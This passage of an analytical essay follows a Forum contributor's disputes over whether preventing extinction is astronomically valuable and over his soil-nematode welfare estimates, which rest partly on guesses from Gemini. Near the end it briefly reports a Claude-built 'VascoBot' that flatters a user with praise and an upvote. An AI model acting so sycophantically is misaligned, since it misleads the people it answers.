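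Grilo answered that his numbers were much more extreme, with next year's lives making up about 10^-43 of the future's expected value, compared with 10^-6 for birth. He then listed biases that might explain why people overrate the prevention of extinction, including deference to authority and imagining only two outcomes. He also criticised a well-known calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and corrected its figure, which should have been ten billion times higher. Cotton-Barratt rightly said that other people's mistakes did not answer his question. The difference in scale doesn't supply the missing mechanism either.

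Larks, another commenter, imagined someone about to be shot. The bullet takes about a thousandth of a second to pass through the body, and blocking it gives the victim perhaps 50 more years, about a trillion times as long. Larks thought advanced AI was like a bullet that humanity has to stop only once. Grilo replied that a person with a bullet just in front of their head has a life expectancy of about a thousandth of a second. If humanity were in that position, its future would not have astronomical expected value to begin with.

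This reply works only if death is nearly certain. Someone who would otherwise live 50 years but has a 10% chance of being shot has a life expectancy of 45 years, and removing that risk adds five. Similarly, a 10% risk of extinction reduces the future's expected value by 10%, which eliminating the risk would recover.

Dan Keys asked readers to imagine many civilisations at humanity's level of technology. Some go on to achieve astronomical value, and some of those narrowly avoid extinction first. Others die out in very similar events, and some of these would have flourished with better luck. Keys concluded that, unless such cases are extremely rare, saving a random civilisation from extinction has astronomical value. Linch asked what reason there was to believe that any civilisation achieves astronomical value.

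Grilo replied, without relying on that doubt, that such civilisations are indeed vanishingly rare. This is hard to reconcile with his own figures, since the distribution behind his 1.40 × 10^52 gives about a 13% chance of more than 10^50 lives. So he must be making the disputed claim that civilisations that die out would almost never have had a great future if they had been saved, rather than claiming that great futures are rare in general.

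Finm thought the usual case for preventing extinction assumes that the future will probably be either close to ruin or close to the best possible outcome, with little chance of anything in between. Similarly, someone on a dangerous raft journey either dies on the way or probably lives a normal lifespan. Grilo did not know whether the future is like this, but said that even if it is, preventing extinction would increase the chance of a near-best outcome only infinitesimally.

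### From the value of survival to its cost

Cotton-Barratt's simplest example was a new risk that has a 1% chance of instantly ending the universe and otherwise does nothing. It lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it restores that 1%. Anyone who denies that preventing extinction has astronomical value must then hold that the risk is astronomically small, that real risks differ from this one in some important way, or that the future isn't astronomically valuable.

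Grilo accepted the example and leaned towards the second answer. He said removing the risk would have astronomical benefits but would be practically impossible. He thought a risk becomes harder to remove as the stakes rise and the time to act shrinks, with the difficulty tending to infinity as that time approaches zero.

The post was about how much is gained when the risk of extinction falls, but Grilo was now granting an astronomical gain, at least in this example, and objecting to the cost of reducing the risk. The two claims need different evidence, and the second does little to support the first. If the future is worth 1.40 × 10^52 lives and the benefit is proportional to the reduction in extinction risk, the benefit of a dollar is below one life only if the dollar reduces the risk by less than about 7 × 10^-53. At that rate, spending $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic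 output, would reduce the risk by 7 × 10^-39. Grilo has not shown that reducing the risk is nearly that hard. In fact, he told Cotton-Barratt that it is astronomically easier than securing a future of 10^50 lives, which again raises the question of why reducing the risk would not help secure such a future.

Cotton-Barratt accepted that high stakes might coincide with difficulty, for instance if altruists had already taken all the easy opportunities, but he doubted that this had happened here. He also saw no way for the stakes themselves to cause the difficulty. The force needed to deflect an asteroid, for example, does not depend on how many descendants people on Earth will have.

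Grilo's main evidence was that measured benefits fade. He repeatedly asked for an example of an intervention whose estimated effect on welfare does not fall to zero within a few centuries, and treated the lack of examples as a strong prior against lasting effects. He also objected to the framework for comparing ways of improving the future in Ord (2023), *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Ord draws humanity's value over time as a curve and measures a change by the area between the old curve and the new one. Grilo thought Ord needed to show that some actions have permanent effects rather than assume it.

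When Cotton-Barratt suggested saving a species, Grilo said he did not see how that would permanently raise welfare, and that he wanted empirical evidence rather than hypothetical cases. Cotton-Barratt replied that nobody can measure effects over such long periods, so people must also reason about causes. He accused Grilo of "dogmatically sticking with the prior" despite noticing a good reason to depart from it, which was that humanity can never spread to the stars if it dies out early. Grilo confirmed that he generalises from measurable effects unless other data contradict them. Cotton-Barratt thought this was likely to produce large errors when applied so far beyond the data.

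Far-future effects may well be almost impossible to predict. The philosopher Tarsney (2020) built two models to test that objection in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. But the fading of ordinary benefits does not establish what Grilo needs. Crisford applied the same idea to extinction. If the effects of today's actions fade, those actions will barely change the chance of extinction in some distant year, given that humanity reaches it, or how good that year is. These assumptions keep U fixed, so they lead back to his formula.

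Grilo argued more convincingly that even if preventing extinction were astronomically cost-effective, it need not be astronomically *more* cost-effective than helping animals or poor people. Cotton-Barratt agreed that, if one takes the reasoning seriously, a great many actions probably have astronomical expected impact. A health programme or a chicken welfare campaign that changes extinction risk by one part in 10^20 also affects an enormous number of expected lives. Which cause comes first therefore still depends on how much each one changes that risk, not just on the size of the future.

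### Successors and the time of perils

Ariel Simnegar took Grilo to be saying that the future would be about equally good under humans, a misaligned AI or another intelligent species. She objected that a successor might have bad values, and that another intelligent species could take millions of years to evolve. In that time, the expansion of the universe would put a vast amount of space permanently out of reach.

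Grilo said he had not meant to claim this and had no strong view on it. But his post contains related guesses. He put the chance that life on Earth would not fully recover from a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago at 0.0513%. If AI replaced biological humans, he thought it very likely that the AI, or some mixture of AI and humans, would be a suitable successor. His sketch of the worst futures covers only extinctions without AI in which no comparable species follows.

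So the post's main argument does not really cover the extinction that most worries his critics. For extinction caused by AI, Grilo's case depends on humanity's successors having value. If they would achieve a fraction f of the value U that humans would, preventing the replacement gains (1 − f) × U for each unit of risk removed. That gain is still astronomical if f is 99%, but preventing the replacement would do harm if f is above 1. Finm thought literal extinction was the wrong test, since AI could make the future go badly in ways that are much more likely.

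Crisford agreed with Grilo's title and thought preventing extinction probably was not astronomically cost-effective, because U was not astronomically large. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century for ever, it would last only about ten centuries on average. An astronomical future requires the risk to be extremely low in nearly all centuries, in which case there is usually little to gain from reducing it. The exception is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

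Grilo does not believe that humanity is in a time of perils, since he thinks the annual risk has generally been falling. Simnegar pointed to a large literature arguing that this century is unusual. Grilo told Crisford that his argument did not depend on whether this is a time of perils, and that it worked equally well if extinction and future 100 each had a 50% chance. This makes his position harder to defend than Crisford's, because he has to explain why preventing extinction would add so little value when he considers the future astronomically valuable. Crisford can doubt the time of perils and conclude that the future's expected value is modest.

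### Pascal's mugging

The dispute resumed in December 2025 over how much credence the time of perils hypothesis deserves. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, had argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, unless something equally large cancels them. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad objected to giving the hypothesis 1% without new evidence. Ambitious forms of the hypothesis combine a risk of 10 to 20% this century, a fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and safety for perhaps a billion years afterwards. Thorstad saw no reason to presume that this combination has a 1% chance, or even one in 100,000. Another commenter, David Mathers, thought the hypothesis was at least not silly, because people generally want to avoid disasters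 and will keep trying to.

In a comment on Thorstad's post, Grilo imagined 10 billion people facing a 10% risk of extinction over ten years and practically none after that. He said removing the risk might postpone extinction by only a second, which would add 317 years of human life in total. But if there is practically no risk after the ten years, humanity should survive once it gets through them. Extinction a second later is possible only if the intervention creates a new danger, which Crisford had found so implausible.

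In *All of Richard Y Chappell's Comments + Replies*, Chappell granted that some rescues gain only a second, but thought that others could secure a vast future and that these account for the high expected value. When Grilo raised his exponential curve again, Chappell said it was only one model. With 99% credence in that model and 1% in Crisford's formula, removing a 1% risk to a future of 10^52 lives is still worth at least 10^48 lives.

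Grilo answered that people choose such weights too generously. If 60% of a group of seven-year-olds said that gravity weakens with the 2nd power of distance, 20% said the 20th and 20% the 200th, the average exponent would be 45.2, which is absurd. He is right that a model does not deserve a weight of 1% just because someone has proposed it. But the case for near-certainty is much weaker for how much of the future a rescued civilisation keeps, because nobody can check that the way physicists can measure gravity.

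Chappell compared this with a common response to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger demands a man's wallet and promises an enormous reward for it. The man doubts the promise, but if he maximises expected value, the stranger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet looks worthwhile. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger threatens human extinction. One response, described in the Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, is to assume that the chance of anyone being able to affect 10^n people is about 1 in 10^n, so that bigger promises don't raise the expected value.

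Grilo thought the comparison made sense. Because he accepts expected value even at tiny probabilities, he cannot just ignore the mugger, and has to argue that the probability shrinks at least as fast as the promised payoff grows. He noted that for any distribution with a finite average, the contribution of ever larger outcomes must eventually fall to zero. In the distribution behind his own figure of 1.40 × 10^52, however, that fall comes only after 10^54 lives. His point therefore does not show that preventing extinction has a small effect on the futures below that limit.

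A stranger's promise also differs from an ordinary danger. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, another Forum post, points out that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks, and that most people who work on AI safety think the risks are higher than that. This answers the worry that extinction is too improbable to bother with, but not doubts about whether the future will be enormous or whether anyone alive now can secure it. Chappell found astronomical stakes much more credible for extinction than for the mugger's promise, and said he had little to add if Grilo disagreed.

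The exchange with Crisford had ended in much the same way on 4 September 2024. Grilo said he did not plan to follow up further. He still guessed that the future is astronomically valuable, "but that no interventions are astronomically cost-effective".

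## 2025 and 2026: stacked estimates about soil animals and complaints about repetition

The chicken campaigns that Grilo favoured in 2024 ask companies for reforms such as using slower-growing breeds. These birds eat about 3.7 kg of feed per kilogram of meat, compared with 2.75 kg for faster-growing ones, and growing the extra feed takes land. In May 2025 he argued that this land use could matter more to wild arthropods, such as mites and insects, than the reforms matter to chickens. In June he added nematodes, microscopic roundworms that far outnumber all other soil animals, and they accounted for most of the estimated effect. At the end of that month, Grilo (2025) concluded in *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* that farming increases the welfare of soil animals by far more than it changes the welfare of farmed animals. He reasoned that fewer soil animals live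 under farmland and that their lives are probably bad.

### Links in the chain

In his June estimate for GiveWell's top charities, Grilo reasoned that saving lives increases farmland because there are more people to feed. He estimated that a dollar adds 0.0157 years of human life, and that each person in a low-income country uses about 8,700 square metres of farmland. Multiplying the two gives 137 square metres of extra farmland for a year per dollar.

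To estimate the number of animals under each square metre, he then took densities of mites and springtails (tiny insect-like animals) in ten types of habitat from a 2023 survey by Rosenberg and colleagues. He had no usable figures for nematodes, so he assumed that every habitat has 51.5 nematodes for every mite or springtail. On that assumption, turning tropical grassland into crops cuts the nematodes under a square metre from 2.93 million to 1.24 million.

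An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have per unit of time. The research group Rethink Priorities had estimated welfare ranges for animals as small as silkworms, and Grilo used neuron counts to extend these estimates to smaller animals. For a young nematode with 240 neurons, he estimated 6.68 × 10^-6 of the human range. This is an expected value, so it already allows for the chance that nematodes feel nothing. Rethink Priorities put the probability that an adult nematode is sentient, meaning that it has good or bad experiences, at 6.8%.

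Finally, Grilo asked Google's AI model Gemini whether these lives are good or bad. Gemini guessed that an average nematode's welfare is −67% of that of a fully healthy one. Removing the nematodes from one square metre therefore gains

1.69 million × 6.68 × 10^-6 × 0.67 ≈ 7.6

years of healthy human life per year. Mites and springtails bring the total to 8.15. Multiplying by 137 square metres gives about 1,110 years per dollar, some 90,000 times the benefit to the people whose lives the charities save.

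Grilo repeated this calculation for other ways of spending a dollar, including the High Impact Philanthropy Fund, which supports health policies such as taxes on sugary drinks, and School Plates, which promotes plant-based meals in British schools. Gemini guessed that soil animals have bad lives. The last column below shows the results if their lives are instead good by the same amount.

| Use of one dollar | Effect on people or farmed animals (years of healthy human life) | Effect on soil animals if their lives are bad | Effect on soil animals if their lives are good |
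|---|---|---|---|
| High Impact Philanthropy Fund | 0.148 | +13,400 | −13,400 |
| GiveWell's top charities | 0.0123 | +1,110 | −1,110 |
| Campaigns for slower-growing chickens | 1.67 | +765 | −765 |
| Buying beef | 0.0002 | +420 | −420 |
| Campaigns for cage-free eggs | 4.59 | +133 | −133 |
| School Plates | 0.890 | −4,980 | +4,980 |

### Good lives or bad

Grilo put the probability that nematodes have bad lives at 58.7%. He got this by drawing a normal curve around Gemini's guess, with 90% of the probability within 5 units on either side, where 1 unit is the welfare of a fully healthy nematode. He chose the 5-unit range himself, tentatively. With a range of 1 unit on either side, the same guess would have given a probability of 86%. Lowering the 58.7% by ten points, with the range unchanged, would reverse every recommendation in the table.

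Toby Crisford, who had argued with Grilo about the value of preventing extinction, pasted Grilo's question into ChatGPT and got positive values for nematodes, mites and springtails. He thought this sensitivity discredited this way of making decisions, since each new piece of information could switch the conclusion between destroying nature and destroying humanity. Grilo replied that he put little trust in anyone's estimates of these animals' lives, including Gemini's, but that most people who work on wild animal welfare would probably also guess that the lives are bad. He added that his conclusions concern small changes, and that nobody has the option of killing all wild animals or all humans.

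That addresses the extreme conclusions but not the sensitivity. Even a marginal decision, such as a donor's choice between GiveWell and School Plates, still depends entirely on whether a nematode's life is good.

The direction of the effect is less robust than its size. In October, *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* (Grilo, 2025) used a simpler formula, in which an animal with n neurons has (n / 86 billion)^k of a human's welfare range. The exponent k sets how quickly the range shrinks as the neuron count falls. A chicken has about 221 million neurons and an adult nematode has 302, so k determines how many nematodes it takes to equal one chicken's welfare range.

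| Exponent k | Nematodes with the same combined welfare range as one chicken |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 13 |
| 0.5 (Grilo's preference) | 855 |
| 1 | 732,000 |
| 2 | 536 billion |

By Grilo's estimates, producing chicken meat removes about 690 million years of soil-animal life for every year a chicken lives. Soil animals therefore matter more than the chicken at any exponent up to 1, the highest he considers plausible, but not at 2. His break-even exponent for chicken, counting all the soil animals he studied, is 1.39.

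His evidence for the exponent is weak. An exponent of 0.188 explains 78.6% of the variance in the welfare ranges in a book by Bob Fischer that sets out Rethink Priorities' current view, but those ranges are themselves estimates. They include no animal with fewer neurons than the shrimp, which has 86,000, so Grilo is extending a curve far beyond its data, as he did with war deaths. A report by Adam Shriver for Rethink Priorities found no straightforward evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities relevant to welfare. Grilo granted that other factors probably matter too, and said he used the formula to reduce noise and to cover animals that the book leaves out.

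### Beef and farmland

Grilo recommended eating more beef because it takes far more land than the other foods he studied, with each kilogram using 326 square metres for a year. He has followed a plant-based diet himself for six years. He ranked research into whether soil animals have good lives above the High Impact Philanthropy Fund, and the fund above eating more beef.

In the top comment, Guillaume Reho, a newcomer to the Forum, said the reasoning was hard to follow and asked why someone who wanted more farmland would choose beef, when giving farmed animals more space would also use land and would improve their lives. Reho also thought that a probability of about 55% was too close to 50% to justify any recommendation, and saw a conflict between advising people to eat beef and advising research that might show this advice to be harmful. Seth Ariel Green, another Forum writer, said the comment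 expressed the "EA consensus" about Grilo's style of analysis. Green inferred this from the comment's votes, which are weak evidence of what most members think and don't show whether Reho was right.

Grilo replied that an extra kilogram of beef means 3.09 more days of life for cows and 1.39 billion fewer years of life for soil animals. He put the benefit to soil animals at 113,000 times the effect on cows. His table gives 37 million times, and the smaller number seems to leave out the 326 square metres of land that each kilogram requires. He agreed that beef was not the cheapest way to add farmland, but preferred sharing uncertain views to remaining agnostic.

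Matthew Dahlhausen called this a false dilemma. If a 90-year-old were about to send a spam message to 100 million people, killing them might prevent 2,000 years of annoyance, but one could just take away their phone. In November, Nematode Lover argued similarly in *If You Care About Nematodes* that anyone who wants fewer soil animals should look for the best way to achieve that, and that it would be surprising if the best way involved torturing farmed animals. Nematode Lover gave the example of property development, which ChatGPT had suggested. Grilo calculated that a dollar spent on buildings covers only 0.002% of the area that a dollar spent on beef adds to farmland. Nematode Lover had never claimed to have researched property, and another commenter suggested biofuel crops, which also take a lot of land. Grilo agreed that cheaper methods exist, but thought few people would fund them.

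Riccardo Zucco worried about doing certain harm for a speculative benefit. He compared it to pushing a man off a bridge to stop a train, without knowing whether the man would stop it or whether anyone was on the track. Grilo answered that a certain gain of one hour cannot outweigh an expected loss of a million hours. This is correct if the expected loss is known, but his example assumes there is one, and nobody knows whether the expected effect on soil animals is a loss or a gain.

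Forum member Nick Laing objected that a community can't switch from campaigning against meat to promoting huge farms because of one extremely uncertain calculation. Grilo agreed that constant switching achieves nothing and said this was why he ranked research first. On 15 November 2025, he wrote in *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?* that he had little idea whether any way of changing land use raises or lowers welfare. Two days later, he commented beneath the beef post, which was then three weeks old, to withdraw the recommendation to increase farmland. He also stopped recommending global health charities for their effects on soil animals.

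He had not changed his mind about whether the animals' lives are good. His new best guess was that farmland tends to have fewer arthropods but more nematodes, whereas his earlier calculation had assumed a fixed ratio between the two. Nematodes had supplied about 93% of the benefit, so losing that assumption was enough to overturn the result. If q is the probability that their lives are bad, and r is the probability that farmland reduces their numbers, the chance that more farmland helps them is

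qr + (1 − q)(1 − r),

provided the two questions are independent. With q at 58.7% and r at 90%, this is 57%. With r at 50%, it is exactly 50%, whatever q is.

Grilo reversed a third link in March 2026. In 2025 he had calculated that better conditions for chickens increase cropland. He now estimated that they would reduce it, because they also make chicken and eggs more expensive, so people would buy less. He still thought the effects on soil animals could be much larger than those on chickens, even if the only soil animals counted were ants and termites.

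### Whether research could settle it

Green was glad that someone does this kind of work but couldn't engage with it deeply, because it depends on assumptions that Green had "no idea how to verify even in theory", such as the 55% probability that nematodes have bad lives. Green didn't know how many hours it would take to form any opinion on that, and asked Grilo for a primer explaining his assumptions and why he reasons as he does.

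Mo Putera, another commenter, had GPT-5 draft a primer, which Grilo called a pretty good sketch, but Green wanted Grilo's own version. Grilo recommended one of his posts about the number of neurons in animal populations and told Green to ignore whether its welfare estimates were positive or negative. Green replied that this was the sort of instruction a primer should explain. Grilo clarified that his case for research requires only that the effects on soil animals be much larger than the effects on the people or animals a charity is trying to help. That is a reasonable answer about research, but the advice to eat beef had depended on whether welfare was estimated to be positive or negative.

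When Putera asked why so few people were persuaded, Grilo guessed that readers who like quantitative analysis understand his arguments but disagree with him about the facts or morality. Green's difficulty was different, because Green had no view about nematodes that could conflict with Grilo's.

Henry Howard doubts that research can help at all. In *What would you do to increase the welfare of sentient soil animals*, posted in December, Grilo (2025) asked readers to imagine that only soil animals and microorganisms could feel anything. Howard called the questions of whether soil microbes are sentient, and whether their lives are good, "completely unanswerable", and said he would not know where to begin with a billion dollars. Grilo suggested that Rethink Priorities extend its review of the evidence on sentience to soil animals, and that researchers record how these animals spend their time,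 including time spent eating, mating or being eaten.

Howard answered that even a complete record would not show how a worm's suffering compares with a person's. People can partly imagine being a chicken in a cage, but not being a nematode. Howard also pointed out that existing welfare ranges are extremely wide even for larger animals. Grilo called this last objection "very fair" and said he would now put comparisons between species ahead of finding ways to help soil animals. He knew of no intervention that robustly increases welfare and was not confident that this would ever change.

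Some of the questions do look open to study. Grilo has quoted a 2024 paper by Andrews reporting that nematodes learn from experience and that morphine slows their response to heat. Another commenter suggested studying what nematodes learn to approach and avoid, and expected this to narrow the range of reasonable probabilities without giving a firm answer. Such work could change how likely it seems that nematodes feel pain. It is much harder to see how it would determine an exponent, and the huge number of animals is not a reason to fund the research unless some result could change where money should go.

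### Posts, comments and repetition

Other complaints concerned how often Grilo raised the subject. He shared six posts about soil animals, published between 9 May and 7 August 2025, in the Slack chat channels of Hive, an online community for farmed-animal advocates. Hive's managing director, Kevin Xia, then asked him to stop. In *Should I have been asked to stop posting about soil animals*, Grilo (2025) reported that Xia said the posts were similar to each other, few people engaged with them, and their frequency clashed with Hive's rules on self-promotion. Xia added that sufficiently different posts on the topic would still be welcome.

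Grilo had suspected controversy was the real reason, but Xia told him it played no part. Grilo found this credible because a colleague of Xia's had shared the first five posts in Hive's newsletter. He would still have set a higher bar for restricting content, especially content that might counter groupthink. Xia praised him for showing Hive the draft first and for an unusually civil exchange.

Jason, a Forum commenter, supported the request but would have preferred a pause followed by a limit on how often Grilo could post about this topic. That would have let Grilo reach new members from time to time and refine his position for existing ones.

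Howard would have supported a ban because of the content. Howard considered a focus on nematodes absurd and thought it made people less likely to take more reasonable ideas about animal welfare seriously, citing a tweet with 5,000 likes that mocked concern for barnacles scraped off sea turtles. Grilo replied that the people most put off by concern for barnacles were those who cared most about turtles, and that radical ideas can make moderate ones more acceptable. Neither had evidence that discussing soil animals changes support for other animals.

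Green rejected the worry about reputation, arguing that Grilo is not a spokesperson for effective altruism and should ask the questions he finds important, which others can ignore. Laing thought the reputational risk was real, and that a group for people helping farmed animals was a poor place to argue that their work might do harm. He considered the Forum a safer place to argue this, in dedicated discussions and "not on every single animal welfare post".

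Laing had made the same complaint on the Forum. He strongly downvoted one of Grilo's comments, though he thought its argument was decent, because he felt that raising downstream effects under every post distracts from what its author wants to discuss. He added that Grilo would have pushed in the opposite direction about six months earlier. Another commenter thought Grilo's comment was relevant because the post was about whether dairy is as bad as people think.

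Grilo conceded that many readers already knew his point and disliked the repetition, but he hoped to reach those who had missed it. In the Hive thread, he agreed that he should not comment about soil animals on every animal welfare post and denied doing so, but thought most people would still like him to mention them less often. He said he chose to comment on more prominent posts and on those by authors who might be receptive, which may be why some readers felt he was commenting everywhere.

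Nematode Lover objected to Grilo "derailing" discussions of farmed animals in the comments, but not to his writing posts about soil animals. Grilo responded that if charities for farmed animals might be doing no more good than burning money, people should want to discuss it. That is a fair reason to raise the point with a charity once, but a much weaker reason to repeat it under posts by different people, especially while the conclusion keeps changing.

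The Forum's topic page *Soil invertebrates* lists twelve posts by Grilo from May to October 2025 and seven from November 2025 to April 2026. Green noted in early November that Grilo was the only contributor. By the end of April, the page listed eight posts by other people, including *Debating Vasco Grilo About Soil Nematodes* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025). In another, from February 2026, the user AgentMa asked a "VascoBot" programmed by the AI model Claude about the highest form of love. The bot thanked AgentMa for the great question, announced a strong upvote and recommended expected total hedonistic utilitarianism.

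Nobody seems to have complained in the same way about how much he posts on AI. In September 2026, Grilo shared articles on global inequality and economic growth after advanced AI, but he did so in his own posts, whereas most of the irritation over soil animals had been about his comments on other people's posts.
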